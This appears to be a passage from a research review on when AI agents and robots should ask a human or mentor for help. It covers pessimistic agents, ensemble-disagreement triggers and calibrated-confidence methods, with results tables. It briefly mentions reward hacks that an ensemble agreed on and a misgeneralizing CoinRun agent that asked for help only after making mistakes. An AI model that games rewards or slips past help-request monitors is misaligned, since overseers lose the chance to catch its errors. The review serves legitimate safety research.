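| World model | Probability | Familiar action | New action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β at 80%, the agent keeps only A and B and prefers the new action, whose worst case is 0.8. With β at 95%, it also keeps C. The new action's worst case is then zero, so the agent prefers the familiar action.

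Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before, which covers disasters that nobody thought to describe in advance. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

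(1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the starting probability of a pessimistic model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favor the true model over the pessimistic one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always keeps the pessimistic model, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% means setting β to 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

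The proof assumes that the true world model is in the agent's set. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable model, but no real computer could run the resulting agent.

A handful of fine-tuned copies gives no reason to believe the assumption. The theory needs a set of models large enough that every possible disaster of a certain complexity is predicted by at least one of them. Five copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint make similar predictions, and nothing in their training makes one of them predict that an untried action will end badly. If all five predict a reward between 0.8 and 0.9 and the true reward is zero, the worst-case estimate is still 0.8. The reward hacks on which all members agreed are a practical example.

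Later theory has explored other assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. This seems more realistic, but it requires a measure of similarity that separates harmful situations from safe ones, and a checkpoint with faulty features could easily represent the two as similar.

### Early tests with robots

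Robotics researchers tested the threshold rule well before anyone built robots on large pretrained models. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy an expert's actions. The DAgger method lets the robot act during training and adds the expert's corrections to its data. The corrections help the robot learn to recover from its own mistakes, but letting it act during training means it may do something dangerous.

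Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the learner act only if an ensemble of small networks disagreed little and their average action was close to the expert's. When they tested the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, the disagreement condition let the learner act mostly near states it had already seen. The closeness condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where it matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the disagreement condition alone produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. They gave no method for choosing the conditions' thresholds.

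In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the user chooses how often a robot may ask for help. The method then sets the threshold for asking, based on how much the ensemble disagreed in states the robot has already visited. With the rate set to 1%, disagreement triggered requests in 1.15% of steps. Each ensemble member learned from its own random resample of the demonstrations.

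They added a second trigger because a robot can also fail in a familiar state, such as when a ring is stuck against the peg it should go over. They trained a separate network to predict the chance of completing the task, and the robot asked for help if either the disagreement or the predicted risk of failure was too high. The table shows results for a simulated task of putting a ring on a peg.

| What triggers a request | Success without help | Success with help | Requests per successful attempt |
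| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Predicted risk | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
| Either one | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| A person watching the robot | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |

When disagreement was the only trigger, help reduced the failure rate from 51% to 10%, preventing about 80% of failures. When predicted risk was the only trigger, help prevented about 22%. But the robot asked for help about four times as often with the disagreement trigger, and 20 attempts is a small sample, so this doesn't prove that disagreement is the better signal. Using both triggers worked best. The robots in each row had also learned from different corrections, which explains why their success rates without help varied.

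These are encouraging results for ensembles, but neither study tested members fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint.

### Robots that know several ways to do a task

In more recent tests, ensemble disagreement caused many needless requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared EnsembleDAgger with a method based on the calibrated confidence of a vision-language model. In this method, the robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and another model predicts their results. The vision-language model then judges which results fit the instruction, and can also answer "none of the above".

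The researchers used 80 labeled examples to set a probability cutoff that should keep every correct option at least 85% of the time. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control. As with any threshold set on familiar data, the 85% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the labeled examples.

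The table shows human intervention as a percentage of the robot's steps.

| Task | Ensemble disagreement | A person watching the robot | Calibrated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cup in a bin | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Insert a block | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 27 | 20 | 5.8 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that uncertainty about actions is a poor sign of failure when a task can be done in several ways. In their demonstrations, for example, the cup goes into either of two bins, so ensemble members could disagree even when each had a good plan. Menda and colleagues had assumed that the expert mostly does things one way, which is not true of these tasks.

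The comparison somewhat favors the new method because a question to the user counts as only one step. The percentages also don't show how many failures each method would have caught, and asking less often is better only if the method doesn't miss more mistakes.

### Disagreement against signals from one policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested whether requests for help went to the right situations in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They used SmolVLA, a small model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. For each of ten simulated household tasks, they calculated the model's uncertainty at 50 starting positions, before the robot moved. They then handed the most uncertain cases to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper.

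One of their signals was the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Another measured how far a situation was from the training data in one policy's internal features. With a single training example at distance d, this score is approximately

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets the scale. The score is near 0 for a situation that matches the example and approaches 1 far away from it.

The first two columns of results show how much better each signal did than requesting help at random, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect choices made in hindsight. The last column shows how many cases the robot had to hand over to keep overall success within two percentage points of the stronger policy's.

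| Signal | All cases together | Within each task | Cases handed over (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 79 |
| Spread of one policy's own actions | 0.29 | 0.06 | 87 |
| Distance from one policy's training data | 0.51 | 0.11 | 70 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | 68 |

Disagreement did much better than the spread of one policy's actions but no better than the distance score. Counting the demonstrations of each task worked just as well as disagreement. Disagreement mostly identified tasks that the policy had barely practiced, which is useful when nobody has counted the demonstrations. Within a task, it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which starting positions needed help. Much of the outcome within a task was random, which limited every signal.

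Handover rates were high partly because the first policy was weak. It succeeded in 24% of attempts at one stage of training and about half at a later one, compared with about 80% for the stronger policy.

The researchers then made the cases within each task more varied by rewording instructions and blacking out a camera, among other changes, and trained the stronger policy to handle these changes. Within tasks, disagreement now scored 0.40, and the robot had to hand over only 27% of cases. The distance score reached 0.46, with only 24% handed over. Some changes were still hard to detect. When the robot's position reading was off by 3 cm, disagreement ranked the altered case above a normal one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

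In the linear model of fine-tuning, disagreement is a kind of distance from the training data, which helps explain why the two signals perform similarly. The distance score took 8.9 minutes of computation for 500 cases instead of 38.8.

Keller and colleagues don't make clear whether the two policies started from the same vision-language checkpoint, so their experiment can't show how much a shared checkpoint would weaken the requests for help.

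Asking for help is also useful only if the helper can do better. When the target object was mostly hidden, the stronger policy did nine percentage points worse than the first. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that the best rule does not simply defer wherever the model is most uncertain. A user can clarify an ambiguous instruction but may not know a missing fact.

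### Language-model agents

Most tests of help requests in language-model agents use signals from a single model. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *SIL* (2025) comes closer to an ensemble because it compares several sampled interpretations of a user's command. It treats large differences as a sign that the command is unclear, but it may miss a misunderstanding that all the samples share.

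In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. Asking for help consistently improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The experiment used a single agent, but an ensemble whose members inherited features that omitted something important to the task would probably have the same problem.

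No one appears to have published a test in which disagreement among fine-tuned copies of a frontier-scale model triggered requests for help. A useful test would compare an ensemble of copies from one checkpoint with an ensemble of models from separate pretraining runs. Researchers would set both to ask for help equally often, then count the dangerous actions each allowed without asking.
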